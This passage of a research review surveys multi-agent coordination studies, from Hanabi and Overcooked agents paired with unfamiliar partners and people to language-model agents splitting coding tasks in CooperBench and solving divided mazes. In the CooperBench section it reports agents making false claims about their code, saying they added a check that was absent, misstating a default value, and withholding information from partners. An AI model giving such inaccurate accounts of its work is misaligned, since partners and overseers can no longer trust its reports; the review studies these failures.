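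A high α can also prevent good coordination. In a version of the cat-and-dog game where stopping earns 1 point, agents learned to remove the wall when doing so subtracted 3 points, which left them with 7. When the penalty was 8, removing the wall would still have earned 2, but Alice learned to stop the game for 1 because the randomness that prevented arbitrary codes also made Bob too unreliable at naming an animal he could see. In Yokai, a newer cooperative game, the gap between scores with training partners and scores with others closed only when α was so high that the agents learned almost nothing useful.

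In Hanabi, most of the gap between independent PPO's self-play and cross-play scores came from the size of the entropy bonus used in training. Researchers who tuned this setting only for self-play would have missed the improvement in cross-play. This does not directly explain SAD's cross-play score of 2.52, because SAD uses Q-learning, which doesn't have this bonus. The 2020 experiment that tested SAD also mixed network shapes, whereas Forkel and colleagues' table compares agents that differed only in their random seeds.

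### Do random seeds stand in for independent developers?

Testing agents trained with different seeds is easy, but these agents may be more alike than agents from different developers. In *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) measured how often an unfamiliar partner would choose the same action as an agent's training partner. This agreement correlated strongly with the score the agent and the unfamiliar partner achieved together, with a correlation between 0.87 and 0.91 for each of three training methods.

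Yu and colleagues trained ten SAD agents that differed only in their seeds, and the agents scored 14.12 in cross-play, far above the 2.52 reported in 2020. Adding Other-Play lowered the score to 11.35, and it also lowered the scores of the other two methods. The training set-ups differed from those of 2020 in other ways too, so we can't attribute the whole change to the network shapes. But the benefit of Other-Play depends on the method and settings it is used with. Muglich and colleagues' Other-Play agents had a low cross-play score, which fits this.

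Agents sometimes coordinate better with partners trained by a different method than with partners trained by the same one. Agents trained with VDN, one of three methods Yu and colleagues tested, averaged 7.70 with agents from other VDN runs and 9.97 with agents trained by other methods. The researchers also improved all three methods by replacing a fifth of the partner's actions with random ones late in training. This raised VDN's cross-play score to 11.38 and SAD's to 14.70.

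Wolski and colleagues tested the use of seeds directly in August 2026. They used Other-Play with independent PPO in Yokai, in 22 implementations that differed in details such as network type and depth, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and discount factor. Training each implementation with eight seeds gave 176 policies. They kept the 11 implementations that averaged at least 5 in self-play.

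| Pairing | Mean cross-play score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

These results make a large difference unlikely, but the intervals do not rule out a difference of a few tenths of a point. Three of the eight seeds in one implementation produced noticeably weaker agents, so researchers running a smaller test could easily have attributed a few bad runs to the implementation.

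The test simulates independent developers by varying details that the researchers chose from earlier work. Real developers might interpret an algorithm's description differently or make different mistakes. Wolski and colleagues note that off-belief learning, Q-learning and other games remain untested.

### Agents that play with people

Human players use conventions that did not come from any training run. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each played one game with an agent trained with Other-Play and the auxiliary task, and one with a leading self-play agent. The researchers randomised the order and told the participants nothing about either agent. Two people played each deck, one with each agent, so that an easy or difficult deal would affect both agents equally.

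| Result | Other-Play agent | Self-play agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 15.75 | 9.15 |
| Games in which the team lost all lives | 45% | 85% |
| Decks on which it scored higher | 15 | 3 |

The two agents tied on the other two decks. A difference this large would be unlikely by chance, but the trial tested only one agent from each method. Teams kept their points after losing all three lives, which made the averages higher than they would have been under the usual rule. Hu and colleagues mention an earlier hand-written agent, designed to play with people, that averaged about 15.

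The self-play agent had scored 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their seeds. Coordinating well across seeds therefore did not guarantee that it could play with people.

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) compared two agents trained with human data with experts who had each played Hanabi for more than 500 hours. Random usernames and delays before each move hid which players were agents. Both agents outscored the experts when paired with a range of unfamiliar people. The experts did better with other experts, although each group played few games.

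Trials with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built simulated human players. They trained networks to copy the moves in 101,096 two-player games from the website hanab.live, then improved them with reinforcement learning that penalised departures from the copied behaviour. The resulting "human proxies" predicted the moves in unseen two-player games 63% of the time, slightly less often than the networks before reinforcement learning. But they lost all their lives in at most 0.1% of two-player games, compared with 11% to 18% for the earlier networks.

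The researchers run the proxies on their own server and allow each entrant 1,000 games, to prevent developers from training on the proxies. They released only 1,858 of the two-player games for training. The table shows some of their two-player results.

| Agent paired with the proxies | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Human proxies | 22.76 | 23 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 22 |
| Best response to copied human play | 19.41 | 20 |
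| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 |
| Independent PPO | 10.16 | 14 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the players' conventions described | 9.91 | 0 |
| Copied human play alone | 2.12 | 0 |

Off-belief learning did best, although it used no human data. An agent trained to respond to imitated human play scored 19.41 with the released games and 22.59 when the researchers trained it on the full collection. Human data can therefore help a great deal, but the methods tested could not use a small sample well enough. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean, probably because some games ended in zero. DeepSeek-R1 played only 100 games, so its result is less certain, and because it is a language model from early 2025, the result is weak evidence about newer models.

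The players on hanab.live follow variations of a published set of strategies, so other people may play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues say the proxies still need testing in direct play with people.

### Measuring the conventions themselves

Fukushima and Puphal looked for conventions directly, by examining every card that players chose to play. The hints so far and the visible cards determine an exact probability that the card is out of order. The convention gap is then

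average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

A player who fails much less often than predicted must be getting information beyond the literal content of the hints. A convention could explain this, but the failure rate would also be lower than predicted if the partner tends to hint at playable cards.

Level-1 agents trained with off-belief learning had a gap of 1.57 percentage points, which rose with each level to 21.68 at level 5. People had a gap of 26.16 points in 425 games from hanab.live. The people scored 18.52 on average in those games and the level-5 agents scored 24.16, so greater skill does not explain people's larger gap.

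About three quarters of the level-5 gap came from cards that agents played immediately after a colour hint. A colour hint doesn't reveal the card's number, so these plays should have failed 41.1% of the time, but they failed only 0.8% of the time. This fits a convention that a colour hint marks a card as playable. Human players had almost the same gap on these plays.

People also used the "finesse", a convention that the agents had hardly learned, in which a hint about one card means that the partner should play a different one. In 193 cases, a person played a card that no hint had identified, immediately after a colour hint about another card. Based on the literal meaning of the hints, 69.6% of these plays would have failed, but only 5.7% did. Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may prevent agents from learning such an indirect meaning because it relies on a fixed base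 policy.

The same pattern appeared in the games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. Fukushima and Puphal found that agents trained to copy human play kept the common conventions but lost those particular to individual players. Tests that use these agents in place of people may therefore miss some misunderstandings that would occur with actual players.

Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much the level-5 agents depended on their conventions. When they stopped both agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. The agents often played the card a turn later instead, so the hint kept its meaning. Forbidding them to play any card known only by its colour lowered the score by 5.77 points.

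The researchers then blocked the eight kinds of play that contributed most to the gap. The agents lost 1.84 points when all eight were blocked together, compared with a total of 0.77 when each was blocked separately, because they could no longer replace one convention with another. These losses might shrink if the agents retrained under the restrictions.

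## Overcooked: agents paired with people

Hanabi players can misunderstand each other because each sees cards that the other cannot. Overcooked is a simulated kitchen based on a video game. Both cooks see everything, but each still has to predict where the other will walk and which job the other will do.

### The kitchen

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced the simplified version of Overcooked that researchers now use. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, let the soup cook for 20 time steps, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each serving earns both cooks 20 points, whoever did the work. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of it.

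The cooks need compatible routes because they cannot share a square. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) explains that if both try to enter the same square, neither moves. Two cooks who meet in a corridor are therefore stuck until one gives way. They also need compatible roles. If both fetch the last onion for a pot, one trip is wasted, and if each waits for the other to bring a dish, nobody serves the soup.

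| Layout | What the cooks have to work out |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | How to get past each other in a small space |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Who does which job, when each is closer to different equipment |
| Coordination Ring | Whether to go round clockwise or anticlockwise |
| Forced Coordination | How to pass items between rooms, since neither can make soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Whether to carry onions round a loop or pass them over a counter |

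### Training with a model of people

Carroll and colleagues recorded pairs of people playing and kept between 12 and 17 games for each layout. They split the recordings in two and trained a neural network on each half to predict a person's next action, a method called behaviour cloning. One network served as a training partner and the other stood in for people during tests, so the agents were tested with a partner they had not trained with. The simulated players sometimes got stuck, for example by walking into each other, so the researchers made them act at random after three steps in the same place.

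The study compared three kinds of agent, all based on the same reinforcement learning algorithm:

- Self-play agents trained with themselves.
- Population agents trained in groups of three. Every pair in the group played together, and the program regularly replaced the worst agent with a modified copy of the best.
- Human-model agents trained with the copied player. In most layouts they started with self-play, because agents that started with a competent copied player often let it do all the work.

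The self-play and population agents did very well with their own partners but much worse with the stand-in for people. The human-model agents did much better with the stand-in than either of them. The stand-in's weaker play explains only part of the drop, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored well above the self-play agents when paired with it.

The researchers then recruited 60 people online. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent, for 400 time steps per layout. The human-model agents earned more than the other two kinds in three layouts and about as much as the better of them in the remaining two. Across all layouts, their advantage was statistically significant over both self-play agents (p = 0.01) and population agents (p < 0.01).

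This advantage was smaller than in simulation, and it depended partly on which games the analysis included. Carroll and colleagues excluded 41 games, including many in which people mainly watched the agent or got in its way. With the uncooperative games included, the advantage over self-play agents narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06).

In Asymmetric Advantages, self-play agents used only the top pot, so they stood waiting beside it while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population agents usually expected traffic to flow in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way. Human-model agents often adapted to the route a person chose.

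People also learned to work around the agents' habits, which the stand-in could not do. Carroll and colleagues suggest this is one reason self-play agents did better with people than in simulation. They also suggest that the human-model agents had a smaller advantage in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit because the copied players were poor there.

An inaccurate model of people can seriously hurt coordination. A planning program did well when the researchers gave it the exact model it would play with, but when they gave it the other model, the pair often got stuck in loops for the rest of the game.

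### Fictitious Co-Play

A population helps only if its members behave differently. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, point out that agents with a shared reward tend to become alike when they train together, since each does better by matching the others. Their remedy, Fictitious Co-Play, keeps the training partners apart:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play in separate runs that differ only in their random seeds.
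2. Save three versions of each agent: one before training, one that earns about half of its final reward, and one at the end.
3. Freeze all 96 versions so that they no longer learn.
4. Train a new agent with partners drawn at random from the 96, rewarding it for how well it does with all of them.

Because the partners are frozen, only the new agent can adapt. If some partners circle the kitchen clockwise and others anticlockwise, the new agent earns more reward by adapting to its partner's direction than by always choosing the same one. Training with the less skilled versions prepares it for partners who make mistakes or stand still.

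Strouse and colleagues tested which kind of variety among training partners mattered. The table shows the average number of soups per game with three kinds of unfamiliar partner. "Varied networks" means the training partners also differed in the size of their networks and whether they had memory.

| Training partners | With a model of people | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
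|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, varied networks | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |
| Fully trained only, varied networks | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |

In a trial, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games and received $0.10 for every soup served. Each person played with agents from every training method. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent served more soups than teams with self-play, population or human-model agents (p < 0.001 for each comparison). People also preferred Fictitious Co-Play agents to the others, though the preference over human-model agents was only just significant (p = 0.047). Fictitious Co-Play agents moved in 35% of time steps, more than any other kind, which suggests that people blocked them less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me".

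The result does not settle whether training with varied partners works better than training on human data. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per layout, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them to train the human model. Their copied players performed better than the 2019 ones in three layouts and worse in two. People in their trial also changed partners every minute, so they had little time to learn an agent's habits, whereas each person in the 2019 trial kept the same kind of agent throughout.

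### Why a varied population can still miss a partner's convention

Training runs produce some conventions much more often than others. If a run has probability q of learning a particular convention, the probability that none of N independent runs learns it is

(1 − q)ᴺ

The chance that none of 32 runs learns a particular convention is about 3% if each run has a one-in-ten chance of learning it, but 72% if each has a one-in-a-hundred chance. People may follow a convention that training rarely produces. Strouse and colleagues found little improvement beyond 32 runs, but they warn that a more complex game might need an unrealistically large population.

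More runs may not help if a person wants something that the reward leaves out. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that serves both onion and tomato soup. A person who dislikes onions might pick up only tomatoes. When a partner did this, a Fictitious Co-Play agent kept adding onions, and the mixed soups were worthless. Maximising the reward doesn't require avoiding onions, so a population trained only to do that is unlikely to include a partner that avoids them.

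Another approach deliberately looks for incompatible conventions. *CoMeDi*, the method in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), trains agents to score well with copies of themselves but badly with the other members of the population. In a study with 25 people, it was the only one of four agents to score higher than an expert human partner in Coordination Ring (p = 0.045). People in the study followed several conventions in that layout, so copying the most common one would not have been enough.

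### Incompatible conventions or unfamiliar situations?

An agent can also fail with a new partner because the partner leads it into situations it never encountered in training. A self-play agent that always uses the top pot may not have learned what to do when the bottom one is full, even if it has no preference between the two.

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation was unlikely to account for their results. Population agents should have seen more situations than self-play agents but had the same problems, and planning programs did badly with the stand-in even though they can plan from any situation. The researchers still accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost reward.

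*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) uses a small game to show that failures caused by unfamiliar situations can look like a clash of conventions. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons, which lights a bulb, and Bob guesses the animal. Every button lights an odd-numbered bulb for one animal and an even-numbered bulb for the other, so Bob can always identify the animal from the bulb. But Bobs trained by self-play failed with new partners because they had seen only the bulbs that their own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random guessed correctly with every partner.

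To separate the two explanations in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues trained ten agents by ordinary self-play and ten by self-play from varied starting points. They repeatedly paired the agents in the second group with one another, saved every tenth situation from those games, and started later training games from the saved situations. These agents still learned only by playing with themselves, so they could learn to handle situations that other agents created but could not develop a convention by practising with those agents.

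| Layout | Ordinary self-play score | Ordinary cross-play score | Self-play score, varied starts | Cross-play score, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Cross-play scores rose sharply in the three layouts where ordinary agents had coordinated badly. In Forced Coordination, the gap between self-play and cross-play fell from 61 points to 8, so unfamiliar situations explain most of that failure. The evidence for this explanation is weaker in Coordination Ring, where the gap fell from 118 points to 71. Agents moving around the ring in opposite directions could account for some of the remaining gap.

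The test is more useful for diagnosing the problem than for solving it with unknown partners, because the saved situations came from the same agents that later played together. A developer would not have such recordings of an unknown partner.

The Fictitious Co-Play results also fit this explanation. When paired with the model of people, agents that had trained with partners from only four training runs, each saved at three skill levels, delivered 8.4 soups. Agents that had trained with 32 fully trained partners delivered 4.7. The group of 32 probably contained more conventions, but the half-trained and untrained partners in the smaller group would have created a wider range of situations.

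Ordinary self-play agents coordinate with each other without trouble in two of the five layouts. But in Asymmetric Advantages, Carroll and colleagues saw agents wait at one pot while people used the other. As in the Hanabi trials, agents that coordinate across training runs may still fail to coordinate with people.

### One partner, many kitchens

Carroll and colleagues suggested training a single agent on arbitrary layouts, which they hoped would force it to learn more general ways of coordinating. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), by Jha and colleagues, tests this idea. The agents train only by self-play, but across many environments instead of one. They coordinate with new partners in environments they have never seen, and also cooperate successfully with people.

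Training in varied kitchens discourages habits tied to one layout, such as "always use the top pot", which fails when the only pot is at the bottom. This suggests that the number of situations matters more than the number of training partners, but only for habits that a change of layout can break. "Always go clockwise" works in any ring-shaped kitchen if the partner does the same, and so does "always go anticlockwise", so two agents with different habits can still clash. Varied training can prevent this only if some of the environments make one direction better or teach the agents to give way.

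### When one cook knows the recipe

In the original game, both cooks see the whole kitchen, so neither has to tell the other anything. In OvercookedV2, by Gessler and colleagues, each cook sees only nearby squares, the required recipe changes at random, and in the new coordination layouts only one cook can see which recipe to make. Serving the wrong dish can lose points.

There are three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a larger version. In "grounded coordination", the informed cook can give up some reward to show the other cook the recipe, much as Alice can give up some reward to remove the wall in the cat-and-dog game. In "test-time protocol formation", the informed cook cannot do this, but both cooks learn whether each dish they served was right, so they could agree on a code as they play. In "demo cook", the informed cook can reveal the recipe only by starting to make it.

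Self-play agents scored between about 145 and 195 with their own partners. The table shows the average cross-play score for each training method.

| Layout | Self-play | Varied starts | Other-Play | Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Protocol formation, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
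| Protocol formation, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
| Demo cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Varied starting points, which helped a lot in the original game, left the average score below zero in four of the six layouts. The agents had often learned codes, such as placing a particular ingredient on the middle counter. A new partner could be familiar with that situation and still not know which recipe the ingredient meant. The exception was the simple demo cook layout, where varied starts raised the score from 36 to 112. The informed cook's actions in that layout already show what to make, so its partner relies more on recognising them than on knowing a code.

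Fictitious Co-Play had the highest average score in the first four layouts but still scored far below self-play agents playing with their own partners. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small population and say a larger one might help. Small differences in the table mean little because scores varied widely between pairings.

### Probing and leading a partner

An agent that adapts during play does not need to know its partner's convention in advance. Fictitious Co-Play agents can adapt to some extent, but they train with partners that never adapt to them, so they learn to follow. If a partner starts with a poor convention but knows a better one, an agent that follows will settle for the poor one.

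ConventionPlay, by Sriraman and colleagues, trains agents to find out whether a partner can do better. An early version of the paper defines a convention by how well policies perform together. Sriraman and colleagues require two policies π and π′ in the same convention to satisfy

J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

and two policies in different conventions to satisfy

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ

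where δ is greater than ε. In other words, partners who share a convention lose at most ε compared with the weaker of their self-play scores, while partners who do not share one lose at least δ. If two agents earn 1 for pressing the same button and 0 otherwise, for example, both conditions hold with ε = 0 and δ = 1. This definition leaves no room for a policy that belongs to two conventions, so the later version drops the margins and allows conventions to overlap.

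To identify conventions, the researchers train 30 or 40 agents in separate runs and record every cross-play score. Agents that follow the same convention do well and badly with the same partners, so a clustering program can group them by their rows in the table of scores. The researchers must choose the number of groups. Another method estimates how strongly each agent belongs to each convention, but assumes that any two agents with the same convention work well together. That assumption would fail in a kitchen where the convention gives the cooks different jobs and both agents expect to fill the pot.

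Training then has three stages:

1. Group the self-play agents, which each follow one fixed convention.
2. Train a set of adaptable partners. Each learns to follow at least two conventions but never all of them.
3. Train the final agent with both the fixed and the adaptable partners, so that it has to find out during play what its partner can do.

Grouping also helps correct an unbalanced population. In one test, self-play runs mostly found the easiest of four equally good conventions. Training with each convention equally often raised the final agent's reward by up to 40% when it played with partners spread evenly across the four.

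Sriraman and colleagues tested the full method in three environments. In a repeated matrix game, two agents had 20 rounds to match on one of eight actions. In a rendezvous game, they had to meet at one of six landmarks. In Task-Relay, they passed an object back and forth and applied tools to it, and could finish in five ways. For the case where every convention had a different value, the table shows results as a percentage of the most any agent could have earned with the same partner.

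| Environment | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptable partners | ConventionPlay, adaptable partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game | 95% | 86% | 39% | 81% |
| Rendezvous | 87% | 97% | 75% | 91% |
| Task-Relay | 53% | 63% | 18% | 67% |

ConventionPlay did much better with adaptable partners, and its advantage over Fictitious Co-Play was smaller when all conventions had the same value. In Task-Relay, other agents often got stuck because each waited for the other to commit to a method, whereas ConventionPlay agents had learned to commit first.

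The adaptable partners used for testing were trained in much the same way as ConventionPlay's training partners. With simple hand-written partners that could also switch conventions, ConventionPlay kept a clear lead in the rendezvous game and Task-Relay, but in the matrix game it scored 51% to Fictitious Co-Play's 49%. The tests did not include Overcooked or human partners.

### How much time an agent has to adapt

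The methods differ in how much time they allow an agent to learn about its partner. Carroll and colleagues' human-model agents had no memory, so they could respond to what they saw in the kitchen but could not learn about the person as the game went on. Cross-environment training aims for behaviour that suits a new partner from the start. Fictitious Co-Play agents have memory, but they have only one game to recognise a partner's habits, and each game in the human trial lasted a minute.

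ConventionPlay agents also adapt within one game but give up some reward to do so. In the matrix game, they tried to lead a fixed partner for three to six rounds before following it, while most other agents followed within three.

We can estimate when this is worthwhile. Suppose T rounds remain, the partner's current convention earns v per round, and a better one earns w. The agent spends k rounds trying to lead and earns nothing in them. With probability q the partner then switches, and otherwise the agent follows. Leading is better than following immediately when

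(T − k)[qw + (1 − q)v] > Tv, or q > kv / [(T − k)(w − v)]

If the better convention is worth twice as much and the attempt takes four rounds, an agent with 20 rounds left should try to lead if its chance of success is above 1/4. With eight rounds left, it gains nothing by trying, even if it is certain to succeed.

The calculation treats the partner's abilities as fixed, as ConventionPlay does. People can learn a new convention during play, so an attempt that fails in one game might succeed in a later game with the same person.

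## Language-model agents that can talk: shared coding tasks and divided information

Cooks in Overcooked have to guess each other's plans from how they move. Agents built on language models can state their plans in plain English, ask questions and agree on who does what before they start.

But these agents share a goal in a weaker sense than the agents in the earlier cases. Hanabi and Overcooked agents learned by trial and error to increase a common reward. Developers mostly train language models separately, for general use. Researchers then give two of them a task that counts as solved only if the combined result works. Yadav and colleagues found in their study of costless help that agents may withhold information even when told to cooperate. In most of the experiments here, the two agents are copies of one model, so they have similar habits but have not practised together.

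### Two features, one program

Programmers in a team often change the same program at the same time. Each works on a separate copy, and they merge their changes afterwards. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CooperBench*, turned this arrangement into a test for AI agents. The version they published in January 2026 has 652 tasks, drawn from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. Each task works as follows:

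1. Two agents receive identical copies of a library and one feature each to add. Neither sees the description of the other's feature.
2. Each agent edits its copy in an isolated workspace, where it cannot see its partner's changes. It can take up to 100 actions.
3. Either agent can send a message at any time, and the message appears in the partner's next prompt.
4. A program merges the two sets of changes and runs the tests for both features. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes all of them.

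The researchers ensured that the features were compatible by writing joint solutions that pass every test. But in 77.3% of tasks, their separate reference solutions for the two features conflict, so agents that ignore each other are likely to write conflicting code. The features are small, with an average of 52 changed lines. Agents may also divide the work differently, as long as the merged code contains both features.

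For comparison, a single agent received both features and added them in one workspace. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, calculated from the researchers' counts.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Pair success as a share of solo success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 55% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 39% |
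| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 62% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 73% |

In Khatua and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 25% of tasks when working in pairs, about half their solo rate. Both models date from 2025, so these scores may not reflect how current models perform. Models that were better at programming alone did not reliably keep more of that ability in pairs. MiniMax-M2 solved more tasks alone than either Qwen model but lost the largest share of its success when paired.

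The gap in success rates between solo and paired agents was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents have effort to spare for coordination when the programming is easy. On the hardest tasks, solo agents usually fail too, so working in pairs can't lower the success rate by much.

In a smaller test on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The researchers do not name the model they used, and the two-agent score suggests that these tasks were much easier than average. We would expect some decline if each extra agent adds another feature that must pass its tests. If every agent succeeded independently with the same probability, a two-agent success rate of 68.6% would imply about 83% per agent, which gives 57% for three agents and 47% for four. The actual rates were well below these, so larger teams probably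 had more trouble fitting their work together.

### Why messages prevented conflicts but not failures

Khatua and colleagues repeated the experiment without messages. How they merged the agents' changes matters for understanding the result. An ordinary merge fails if both agents have changed the same block of lines, because the program has no rule for choosing between the versions. In that case, the researchers' program kept both. If the resulting code still failed, a small language model tried to repair the conflict.

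The table shows the percentage of tasks solved with the ordinary merge alone and with all the merging steps.

| Model | Ordinary merge, no messages | Ordinary merge, messages | All steps, no messages | All steps, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.9% | 20.4% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.7% | 27.3% | 25.9% |
| Average of five models | 8.6% | 10.7% | 17.6% | 17.1% |

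With the ordinary merge, messages helped GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents because their changes conflicted less often. But the later merging steps resolved many of the conflicts between agents that had not talked, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

The agents tended to agree on where each would edit but not on what the code should do, so avoiding collisions was not enough. In one task, two agents extended a function that groups items, such as users by city. One had to add an option, off by default, to treat capital and lowercase letters as different, and the other had to add an option to reverse the order of the groups. Both options belonged in the same few lines, so the agents could not edit separate parts of the code.

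The two agents exchanged 10 messages totaling more than 3,000 words, almost all about line numbers and files. The second agent put both options in its version to avoid a conflict. It reported that the capital-letter option was on by default, although the first agent had said it should be off. Neither agent corrected the mistake, and the pair failed. Khatua and colleagues conclude that a single message about the default value would have prevented the failure.

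The researchers' instructions may have contributed to this. They told each agent to implement its own feature, prevent merge conflicts and specify exact line ranges. They did not mention default values or other details of how the code should behave, or state explicitly that the pair would fail if either feature did. They had revised the instructions several times in response to failures, but report only marginal improvements.

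Agents used up to a fifth of their steps to communicate, but they often repeated earlier status reports, left questions unanswered or made false claims about the code.

### What went wrong in 50 failures

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed attempts by hand and looked for the underlying cause of each.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong expectations about the partner | 42% | An agent learned what code its partner would add, then wrote its own part as if that code would not exist |
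| Broken commitments | 32% | An agent promised to add a check at particular lines and reported that it had done so, but the merged code did not contain it |
| Poor communication | 26% | An agent asked which approach its partner preferred and never got an answer |

Although the agents shared a language, the most common kind of failure was that an agent received a clear message but did not act on it. Lowe and colleagues found a similar problem, positive signalling without positive listening, in agents that had learned their own codes.

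Broken commitments did more damage because an agent could not inspect its partner's workspace. Khatua and colleagues also suggest, but have not tested, that the way models are trained may make coordination harder. Developers train models to be wary of claims they cannot verify, which is sensible with users who may try to mislead them, but an agent in an isolated workspace has to rely on its partner's claims.

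The three shares add up to 100%, with no category for ordinary programming errors. They describe how coordination failed in the cases reviewed, but we can't tell from them how many failures better programmers would have avoided.

### How much of the gap comes from poor coordination?

The drop from solo to paired success can reflect divided information as well as poor coordination. The solo agent knows both features, sees all the changes and can run the combined code before finishing. Each member of a pair has only part of this information, so even two agents that communicate well might do worse than the solo agent.

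A later version of *CooperBench*, for a conference in October 2026, adds two comparisons that help separate these explanations. Khatua and colleagues report that pairs of human developers solved nine out of ten tasks under the same coordination constraints, while agents solved only three. Dividing the work therefore does not make the tasks impossible. But the developers may also have been better programmers, which could explain part of the gap.

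The other comparison uses only tasks where each agent can add its own feature when working alone. The best models still failed about half of these tasks when working in pairs, which is stronger evidence of a coordination problem. This evidence is not quite conclusive, since an agent that solved a task once might fail on another attempt.

The January results point to a similar figure. If paired GPT-5 agents wrote the two features as well as a solo agent did, their changes must have fitted together in about 58% of the cases where both features were correct. If the changes had always fitted together, the pairs would have matched the solo score of 48%.

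### Mazes with half the map missing

Puzzles allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can choose tasks that one agent solves easily and then divide the information. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on six-by-six mazes. They made two copies of each maze and hid about half the squares in each copy, so that together the copies contained the full map.

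The study compared three conditions:

- One agent received the full map.
- One agent received both partial maps.
- Two copies of the same model received one partial map each, and had to agree on every move.

*CooperBench* lacks the second condition, which measures how hard it is for a model to combine divided information without a partner. About a third of the models did significantly worse with two partial maps than with the full one. Nearly all of them did worse still when they had to work with a copy of themselves, so divided information accounts for only part of the drop in performance.

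The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones include GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Larger models and models that reason before they answer generally collaborated better, with exceptions such as Grok-3, which did worse in pairs than the smaller Grok-3-mini. Losses were especially large in distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model at lower cost.

One conversation between two copies of Grok-3 shows how agents can misunderstand each other in ordinary English. The first agent described squares by row and then column, without saying so, while the second put the column first. When the second agent reported a wall at (1,2), it meant column 1, row 2, but the first agent read it as row 1, column 2. The first agent could see that this square was clear, but it deferred to its partner's report.

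It then agreed to move down instead, into the actual wall. It had also wrongly told its partner that the square below was clear, when that square was hidden on its own map. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) read the same in either order, so comparing them did not reveal the mismatch. The two agents were like agents that number the same levers from opposite ends, but they could have avoided the problem by stating which coordinate came first.

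### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this approach in August 2026 to 32 tasks and 11 models. Some tasks involve finding a route, some involve relationships between items, and others require an assignment that satisfies a set of rules. Each agent in a pair receives information that is not enough to find the answer alone. The researchers define the tax for a model as

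tax = solo score with all the information − score of two copies with divided information

Scores run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and each is an average over 50 attempts. The solo agent can revise its answer once, which partly makes up for the pair's repeated exchanges. But the solo agent receives the information already combined, so the tax includes the difficulty of putting the pieces together, which Davidson and colleagues measured separately.

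For every model, the loss was largest on route-finding tasks and smallest on tasks with rules to satisfy. Stronger models had smaller losses. The weakest lost about half of their solo success, while two copies of GPT-5 averaged 0.932 out of a possible 1, so their average loss was at most 0.07.

Working in pairs lowered GPT-5's success rate much more in *CooperBench*, by 20 percentage points from a solo rate of 48%. One likely reason is that puzzle partners have to agree on a single answer, which either can check against facts in the conversation, whereas programming partners write separate pieces of code that have to fit together, and neither can see the other's piece. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their puzzles do not directly represent work such as joint programming.

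They trace the failures to four stages of a conversation. Adding four instructions to the agents' prompts, one for each stage, recovered 38.3% of the tax, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 52%. They then removed the instructions one at a time to see which mattered.

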